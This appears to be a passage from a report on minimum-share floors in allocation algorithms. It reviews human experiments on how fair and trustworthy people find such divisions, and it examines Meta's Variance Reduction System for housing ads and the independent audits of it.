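The robot was a UCB algorithm with reserved turns. Each game had 30 turns of seven pieces, and the algorithm rated each player by their average score per turn.

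| Floor for each player | Participants | Turns guaranteed to each player | Who got the other turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90 | 7 or 8 | UCB chose half of all turns |
| 33% | 98 | 10 | UCB chose a third of all turns |
| 50% | 94 | 15 | None left, so the players alternated |

Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how fair the division was to them and to their partner, and how much they trusted the system to divide the pieces well. Claure and colleagues called the lower scorer in each pair the weak player. They expected weak players to give lower ratings as the floor fell, and team scores to fall as the floor rose.

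Weak players trusted the system more with a 33% floor than with a 25% floor (p = 0.037). Their trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but the difference fell just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.061). Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three floors. With the 25% floor, however, weak players rated the division as less fair to themselves than strong players did (3.97 against 4.82, p = 0.035). This gap was not significant with the other two floors.

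Team scores did not fall significantly as the floor rose, even though the fairer divisions gave more turns to the weaker player. The median score was higher with higher floors.

Some participants accepted an uneven division. One wrote that the stronger partner "deserved to play more pieces than myself". Another noticed that the better player got more turns, "which makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

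### How strong the Tetris evidence is

The finding about trust is fragile. Claure and colleagues report p = 0.025 for the overall difference in trust between the floors, but their test statistic, F(2,138) = 3.172, corresponds to about p = 0.045. They also tested two fairness ratings, and neither p-value for trust meets the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for three tests would require. Trust was measured with a single survey question, and participants didn't have to act on their answers.

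The experiment also had no condition without a floor. In pilot games, plain UCB and UCB with a 25% floor divided the pieces in similar ways, so Claure and colleagues left plain UCB out. The two were similar because UCB's uncertainty bonus was large relative to the rewards. The bonus was 2√(ln 30 / n), where n is the number of turns a player has had, and a turn worth 300 points counted as a reward of 1. After 15 turns each, both players had a bonus of about 0.95. For the split to reach 22 turns to eight, the stronger player had to average roughly 155 more points per turn.

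In a game this short, UCB treats people almost equally even without a floor. So the experiment compares mildly uneven divisions with even ones, and it can't show how people react to the neglect that floors are meant to prevent, such as the charity's third group, which would get 1.6% of places under the UCB formula.

The 50% floor is also a limited test, because it is simply turn-taking, which many workplaces already use. Highsmith (2026), in *Do Preferences Matter in Balanced Task Allocation?*, notes that social work supervisors, call centre managers and courts rotate tasks among their staff, and suggests that strong feelings among employees could rule out unequal divisions. But those staff want to avoid an unfair share of the work, whereas a crowd-worker paid by the task usually wants more of it.

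Weak players also tended to score less per turn when the floor was lower. Claure and colleagues suggest that players who got fewer turns may have put in less effort. If so, a floor could offset part of the score lost by giving weak players more turns. But adaptive allocation biases the averages of rarely chosen arms downwards, so the same pattern can appear when effort stays constant. Labelling players "weak" after the game, as Claure and colleagues did, adds to the problem because the label partly reflects early luck.

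### Matching tasks to people

The quiz experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used questions about the United States and India, compared two versions of an algorithm with the same floor, so it tested only whether the system should take the topic into account. The allocation raised scores and people accepted it, but these results are not further evidence for floors.

Using the topic helped pairs more when the two players' knowledge differed. Chen and colleagues fitted a line to the results of the version that used the topic. It predicts about 17 correct answers out of 44 if neither player had a relative advantage in either topic, and about 24 if each player was 40 percentage points better than the other on one topic.

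Only 27 of the 37 pairs answered all the questions about fairness and trust. They rated the version that used the topic no worse than the other version, within a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale. This suggests that people don't mind getting a particular kind of question, at least when they are good at that kind. Workers might feel differently if their guaranteed share consisted of tasks nobody else wanted.

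Chen and colleagues did not compare different floors on people because their simulations suggested that floors would rarely matter in a quiz where each player was probably better on one topic. They did vary the floor in a test using two real users' film ratings, with five genres as the arms. Their fitted line implies that raising the floor for every genre from zero to just under 20% lowered the average reward by about 3%.

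### Whether people notice a small share

People can't value a minimum share unless they have some idea of what they are getting. Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, tested this with 116 pairs in another shared Tetris game. The computer either split the blocks equally or gave 10% to a randomly chosen player and 90% to the other. The researchers told some pairs that a person was dividing the blocks and others that an AI system was.

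| Actual share of blocks | Average share people thought they had | Fairness of the division (1 to 5) | Closeness to partner (1 to 7) | Own score per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.5% | 2.81 | 2.73 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 3.66 | 3.57 | 10.1 |
| 90% | 70.2% | 3.84 | 3.47 | 27.8 |

The players with 10% knew that they had less, although they overestimated their share. The lowest answer on the list was 10%, so they could hardly have underestimated it. They rated the division as less fair and felt more distant from both their partner and the allocator. Their fairness ratings did not depend on whether they believed the allocator was a person or a machine.

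These players were in the same position as a weaker arm in a system that guarantees it 10% of pulls and gives the rest to the best arm. They did not feel fairly treated, even though they were guaranteed one block in ten. Every player got some blocks, so the experiment doesn't show whether 10% felt better than nothing.

Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Attention*, looked for the point at which people start to feel left out. A humanoid robot held practice job interviews with 35 international students in groups of five, and gave more attention to people standing in some positions than in others. The feeling of being ignored rose sharply once a person's share of the robot's attention fell below about 11%, roughly half an equal share. This threshold could help in setting minimum shares, but it comes from one exploratory analysis of a small sample. Each interview also had only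 eight main questions, so the threshold may mostly separate people the robot asked no questions from people it asked at least one.

### What people count as a fair share

Fairness ratings barely changed with the floor in the first Tetris experiment and fell clearly in the second. The shares were much more unequal in the second, but chance also decided who got the extra turns, whereas the better player earned them in the first. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) reports that, in an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, participants allowed substantially more inequality between workers when it reflected performance. A system that visibly follows merit may therefore need a smaller floor to seem fair than one whose choices look arbitrary.

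Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, asked 150 online workers to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. One group saw only their own share and said whether it was acceptable. They accepted shares much more often once these reached the "maximin share", which is what a person could be sure of by dividing the treasure into four piles and taking the worst. Larger shares, even half the treasure or more, were not significantly more acceptable. This supports a floor, but because the maximin share can be close to a quarter of the total, the study doesn't show that people would accept a floor far below an equal share.

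Other groups saw everyone's treasure, and Hosseini and colleagues asked them whether they would like to swap with another pirate instead of whether their own share was acceptable. Fewer of them were content. People may therefore be satisfied with a minimum share when they think only about what they get, but less so when they can compare it with what others get. The Tetris players could compare constantly because each watched the other play.

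Timing also affects judgements. Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 40 people play a shooting game against one robot while a second robot helped both sides. The second robot helped them equally in the first round, but in each of the next two rounds it helped only one side for one of the two minutes. Participants rated the equal round at 3.48 out of 5 for fairness and the uneven rounds at about 1.6, and they trusted the robot's morals more after the equal round. The equal round always came first, though, so some of the drop may be due to the order.

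The participants also watched recordings of their games and rated the robot's fairness at several points. When the uneven help came in the second minute, the rating fell from 3.28 halfway through to 1.82 at the end. When it came in the first minute, the rating fell from 2.88 to 1.92 and then rose only to 2.22, which was not a statistically significant change. This is some evidence for guarantees that hold throughout a programme, since people who get nothing for a long time may still think the system is unfair after it makes up their share.

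A designer also can't assume that people will see a fair allocation as fair. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) designed a rule to balance two workers' skills and preferences, and found that this kind of balancing may not match what the workers consider fair. They tested the rule with only six people, so the finding is tentative.

### Teamwork and team scores

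Uneven allocation can also harm relations among recipients. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (2018), an earlier experiment in this line of work, teams built towers with a robot's help, and members were less satisfied with their relationships when the robot distributed resources unequally. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), a summary of these studies, also reports that people who got more than their teammates felt empowered over them.

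Better relationships did not come with higher scores in the 2023 Tetris experiment, where pairs with equal shares averaged 548 points and pairs with unequal shares averaged 896. Claure's explanation, quoted in Bowyer's *AI in Tetris Game Alters Player Perception and Performance*, is that a player who gets 90% of the blocks practices more and eventually improves. Players who alternate single blocks may also disrupt each other's plans, a problem that turns of seven blocks largely prevent.

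The size of this advantage is uncertain. In the games that participants thought an AI system was running, unequal pairs led by an estimated 194 points in the regression, with a standard error of 175. That difference isn't statistically significant, although the printed table marks it as highly significant. Still, the result is a reason not to assume from the first experiment that shares can be made equal without losing points.

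### Whether people would keep taking part

None of these experiments shows that a floor makes people more likely to stay. The 2023 game came closest, because players could quit after five minutes. But the game ended for both players when either one quit, and Claure and colleagues did not analyse who quit or when. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 comparison of floors in paid work lasting weeks or months. The nearest field evidence is the Lyft study of guaranteed earnings.

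People may also stay although they are unhappy. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, observes that many freelancers remain on online marketplaces for months while clients gradually stop inviting them. A worker who has an open account but no work still counts as a member of the platform, so a test should measure how many hours people are available, which offers they accept and whether they leave.

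Such a test would need a condition with no floor and enough time for the algorithm to start giving some participants very few turns. Participants should earn money from their turns and have another paid task they could switch to. Researchers should measure skill before the algorithm starts, so that early luck doesn't decide who counts as weak. They should assign floors at random to whole teams or separate markets, because guaranteeing tasks to one worker leaves fewer for the others. Telling only some teams about the guarantee would show whether people respond to the promise or to the extra work.

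A test of whether a floor keeps weaker workers from leaving would have to be much larger than the Tetris experiment. If 30% of weaker workers left without a floor and 20% left with one, researchers would need about 290 weaker workers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Tetris experiment had 45 to 49. Researchers would also need to track the stronger workers, who lose turns under a floor and may be the ones who leave.

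## What a proportional rule did in practice: housing ads on Meta

The lawsuit that Patil and colleagues cite in their case for equal access led to one of the few large systems that steer something valuable towards set shares for groups of people. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed with the US government that the people shown a housing advert should resemble, in sex and race, the people eligible to see it. Outside researchers have since tested the software Meta built to do this, so there is some evidence on whether a proportional rule helps the people it is meant to help.

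### The complaint and the settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults within 20 miles of a city, and Meta's algorithms decide which of those people see the ad. In August 2018 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint covering both steps. Meta had already banned advertisers from discriminating, but it acknowledges in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) that outside researchers had also raised concerns about its delivery system.

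When the case reached federal court in June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Meta used information related to sex and race to predict which adverts were relevant to whom. According to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the alleged result was that the people who saw a housing advert differed in sex and estimated race from the people eligible to see it. Meta denied any wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations because the two sides settled the day the case was filed.

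Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It stopped letting housing advertisers use a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and it promised to build a Variance Reduction System to narrow the gap in delivery. The agreement would lapse at the end of 2022 unless Meta and the department agreed on numerical targets for the system. They did, which extended the agreement to four years.

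### The formula and the targets

The settlement counts impressions, meaning the number of times an advert appears on somebody's screen. For each group, Meta calculates two ratios:

eligible ratio = impressions of all adverts, over the last 30 days, among the group's members in the audience / the same figure for the whole audience

delivery ratio = this advert's impressions among the group's members / all of this advert's impressions

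The variance is half the total difference between them:

variance = ½ × (sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|)

Unlike the variance of ordinary statistics, this variance is the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for each group's share to match its eligible ratio. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of an advert's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men.

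The eligible ratio depends on both how many people are in the audience and how much they use Meta's platforms. If an audience has 1,000 women who each saw 300 adverts last month and 1,000 men who each saw 200, the women's ratio is 60%. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which describes the system, Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues defend this baseline because it doesn't depend on how Meta ranks the advert in question, and because Meta already restricts how housing advertisers may choose an audience. However, people who have seen few adverts in the past count for less.

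Meta takes people's sex from their profiles. It estimates race from surnames and zip codes, using census statistics, and sorts people into Black, Hispanic, White and other. The two sides agreed that these shares of housing adverts had to stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
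| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An advert can meet a 10% limit without reaching a small group at all. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% and all their impressions go to White users instead, the variance is exactly 10% and the advert passes.

The formula also treats sex and race separately. Suppose Black men, Black women, White men and White women each make up a quarter of an audience, but half of an advert's viewers are Black men and half are White women. The variances for sex and race are both zero, although no Black woman has seen the advert. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for civil-rights lawyers, criticises the system for missing such discrimination and for ignoring other protected characteristics such as disability.

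### How the system moves the bids

Whenever there is space for an advert on somebody's screen, the adverts that could fill it compete in an auction. Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf, and the highest total wins:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + score for the advert's quality

The bid multiplier is normally 1. If an advert has been shown to women too rarely, the system can raise the multiplier when the viewer is likely to be a woman. Timmaraju and colleagues chose a raised multiplier that would have put a housing advert first in about 40% of past auctions. A second version of the system also lowers bids, using a multiplier that would have put the advert last in about 85% of those auctions.

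The module that chooses whether to raise a bid receives a numerical summary of the viewer's activity and the direction of the advert's latest gap for each group, but not the viewer's sex or race. Timmaraju and colleagues trained it in a simulation, in batches of impressions. If women were under-served and seven of ten impressions went to women and three to men, the reward for the batch was 7 − 3 = 4, plus random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy. The module had to estimate a value for each of the ten viewers so that the estimates added up to about 4. Over many batches, it learned which patterns of activity tended to go with an under-served group.

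Timmaraju and colleagues compare this to a contextual bandit, because raising one bid doesn't affect which viewer comes next, so the module can pick the better action each time. Unlike a bandit, the module stops learning once it is in use. Meta updates the measured gaps as an advert runs, but the rule for responding to them stays the same.

The system has one module for sex and another for race, and it raises a bid only if both recommend it. Suppose an advert has under-served women and Black users. For a Black man, the race module will tend to recommend a higher bid and the sex module will tend to recommend against it, so the bid stays the same. In the version that also lowers bids, the system lowers every bid it doesn't raise, so this man would become less likely to see the advert.

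Meta tested both versions for two weeks on live adverts. Raising bids alone cut the number of adverts over the 10% limit by 54% for sex and 30% for race, compared with no intervention. Raising and lowering bids cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The second version did better because showing an advert less to an over-served group also narrows the gap.

Meta describes several remaining difficulties in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023). Small campaigns give the system few chances to correct a gap, measurements arrive late, and the goals for different characteristics can conflict.

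### What the paired campaigns found

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent experiments on the system. The researchers had no access to Meta's data, so they bought adverts like any other customer. Meta's system applies to any advert that the advertiser labels as housing, so they ran each advert twice, once with the label and once without.

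Real housing adverts must carry the label, so the researchers used six adverts for other things: a hair product, which they expected to reach mostly Black women; golf, which they expected to reach mostly White men; two universities; insurance; and a financial product. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex, and the two copies of each advert went to different lists so that they didn't bid against each other. The researchers tested each advert three times for sex and three times for race, which made 36 pairs. Copies averaged about 1,500 impressions.

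Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so Imana and colleagues drew Black voters from some parts of the state and White voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from the location of each impression.

Without the label, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With the label, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the label, so the system had little to correct.

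Imana and colleagues estimated the eligible ratios from the average delivery of the labelled adverts themselves, which may be circular because it assumes that the system works. But Meta could match more of the White voters on the researchers' lists to accounts than the Black voters, which left audiences about 43% Black and 57% White. The labelled adverts went 42% to Black users and 58% to White users, so the estimate looks sound.

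The labelled copies reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. These are nearly the same finding, since reaching 9.8% fewer people on a fixed budget costs about 11% more per person. Advertisers pay the extra cost, and Meta doesn't tell them how much the system changed their bids.

The estimate of the cost is rougher than the evidence on variance. None of the adverts was for a home, and an advert for a hair product may be harder to balance than one for a flat. The campaigns also lasted only one day, which left little time to make up for the first few hours, before the system took effect. The two copies ran on different lists of voters, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers, though three repetitions make this a less likely explanation for the result.

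Imana and colleagues also labelled the hair advert as employment or credit, two categories to which Meta had extended the system voluntarily. Without a label, 60–65% of its impressions went to Black users. The housing label reduced this share to 43–44%, but the employment and credit labels reduced it only to 55–60%, which left the variance above 10%. The test used a single advert with three repetitions, and Meta had never promised the same limits for jobs and credit. Still, the result suggests that the legal targets for housing made a difference.

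### Meeting the targets without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues' main criticism is that Meta could meet its targets without improving anyone's access to housing adverts. If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50% each, the variance is zero, although 100 men have seen the advert and only one woman has. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advert.

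The targets also permit levelling down, which means making groups more equal by giving the better-served group less, with no gain to the others. Suppose an advert appears 600 times to men and 400 times to women. Because the formula uses only shares, either showing it 200 more times to women or showing it 200 fewer times to men would bring the variance to zero. Broome's principle of fairness has the same weakness, since creditors who all get nothing are treated alike.

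The experiments give some evidence that this happens. In four of the six pairs that used the hair product, the advert reached fewer people in both groups when it had the label. In another pair, one group lost a lot without a matching gain for the other. However, losses are least troubling for this advert, because many of the Black women who no longer saw it were probably the people most interested in it. A similar loss for an advert for a rental flat would matter more, but nobody outside Meta has measured one.

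The other loophole concerns the size of campaigns. Only 81% of the larger adverts must stay within the limit for race, and the targets don't stop Meta from exempting the biggest 19%. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using Meta's published data on about 33,000 political adverts, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% accounted for about 79% of the impressions, whereas exempting 19% at random would have left out only about 19%.

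This shows what the targets allow, which may differ from what Meta does. The Justice Department says that the system operates on all housing adverts, and Meta's account implies that small campaigns are harder to correct, so the adverts that miss the limit may well be mostly small. Outsiders can't check this. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that Meta and the department chose as reviewer, recalculates the variances from tables that Meta supplies. It runs no test adverts and receives no information on costs. Imana and colleagues propose separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would close the gap with little extra effort.

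Austin (2023), a Meta vice president, reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the reviewer's first two reviews found Meta was meeting its targets, and adds that Meta could not wait for experts to agree on what fairness in advertising means. The Justice Department had concluded before the launch that the system would substantially reduce the gaps, and the paired campaigns support that conclusion for race. But the settlement's measure does not show whether more people in an under-served group heard about a home or moved into one.

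### Splitting the budget

To find out whether the higher cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget equally between four campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared their combined result with that of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. They ran this comparison 36 times with the same six adverts. In the great majority of cases, the split budget reached more men, more women, more Black users and more White users, at a lower cost per person.

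They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that each small campaign can look for the cheapest viewers within its own group. Meta's system may instead use the whole group's budget to outbid rivals for particular people.

Splitting an ad budget equally between two groups can still give them unequal numbers of views. If $5 reaches 500 people in one group and 1,000 in the other, the first group makes up a third of the people reached. With one impression each and an eligible ratio of 50%, the variance would be almost 17%, well above the settlement's limit. Splitting the budget in proportion to the expected cost of reaching each group would fix this, but someone would have to keep estimating those costs.

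Housing advertisers also can't use the method themselves, because Meta doesn't let them choose an audience by sex. Meta could do it for them, but it would have to sort individual users by estimated race before showing them adverts, which it designed its own system to avoid. Imana and colleagues present the split as proof that a cheaper method is possible, not as a finished replacement.

### After June 2026

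The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened to the system after that date.

The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the last from late 2024. A review was due for every four-month period, so about five more should have followed, but the page lists none.

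Meta's rules for advertisers haven't changed much. In May 2026, its *Special Ad Categories* page still required advertisers to label housing adverts and barred them from choosing an audience by sex, zip code or a radius under 15 miles. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded Meta's help page on these categories as still online on 10 August, six weeks after the end date. This is weak evidence about the Variance Reduction System, because the labels and targeting limits date from an earlier settlement with civil-rights groups in 2019. Meta could switch off the corrections to its bids without changing these rules.

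Anyone with a Meta advertising account could check whether the system is running by repeating the paired test. If Black users still made up 43% of the hair advert's audience with the housing label and over 60% without it, the system would almost certainly be running. A pair of campaigns cost $40 when Imana and colleagues ran them.

### What carries over to bandits with floors

In this system, the groups of viewers are the arms and each impression is a round. The correction resembles a virtual queue, since both give priority to groups that are behind. But a virtual queue gives a group more priority as its shortfall grows, while Meta's multiplier is the same whether women are one percentage point short or 20. Meta's system can therefore only make an under-served group more likely to see the advert, and its targets allow for some adverts to fall short.

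Meta's rule also differs from a floor, which sets no upper limit. Meta's system aims for a specific share, so it treats too many impressions for men as an error, as well as too few for women. That share depends on the audience the advertiser chooses. If an advertiser picks a town where 90% of the eligible impressions go to White users, the system aims for 90%, and it does nothing for people elsewhere who might have wanted to move there. A floor would have protected small groups better, because a 5% floor for Black users would rule out an advert that none of them saw.

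The warning about levelling down applies only partly to bandits. In the standard bandit model, the system hands out all T rounds, so a place it takes from one group goes to another. The coaching charity can't meet a floor by leaving places empty if its number of places is fixed, but it can if it has a budget instead. Suppose it coaches 9,500 people from the first group and 500 from the third, then adopts a 20% floor for the third. It could comply by cutting the first group to 2,000 places and keeping the third at 500. To prevent this, it would need a further rule that the third group's places must rise, or that the total must not fall. Imana and colleagues suggest the second kind of rule for Meta, under which an advert would have to get at least as many impressions as it would without the system.

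Even an honest attempt to meet the floor can reduce the number of places the programme provides. If a place costs $100 for the first group and $300 for the third, a budget of $1 million pays for 10,000 places when all of them go to the first group, but only about 7,100 when a fifth go to the third. The regret bounds for floors leave out this loss because they assume every round costs the same. The charity would also need to count people, not only places.
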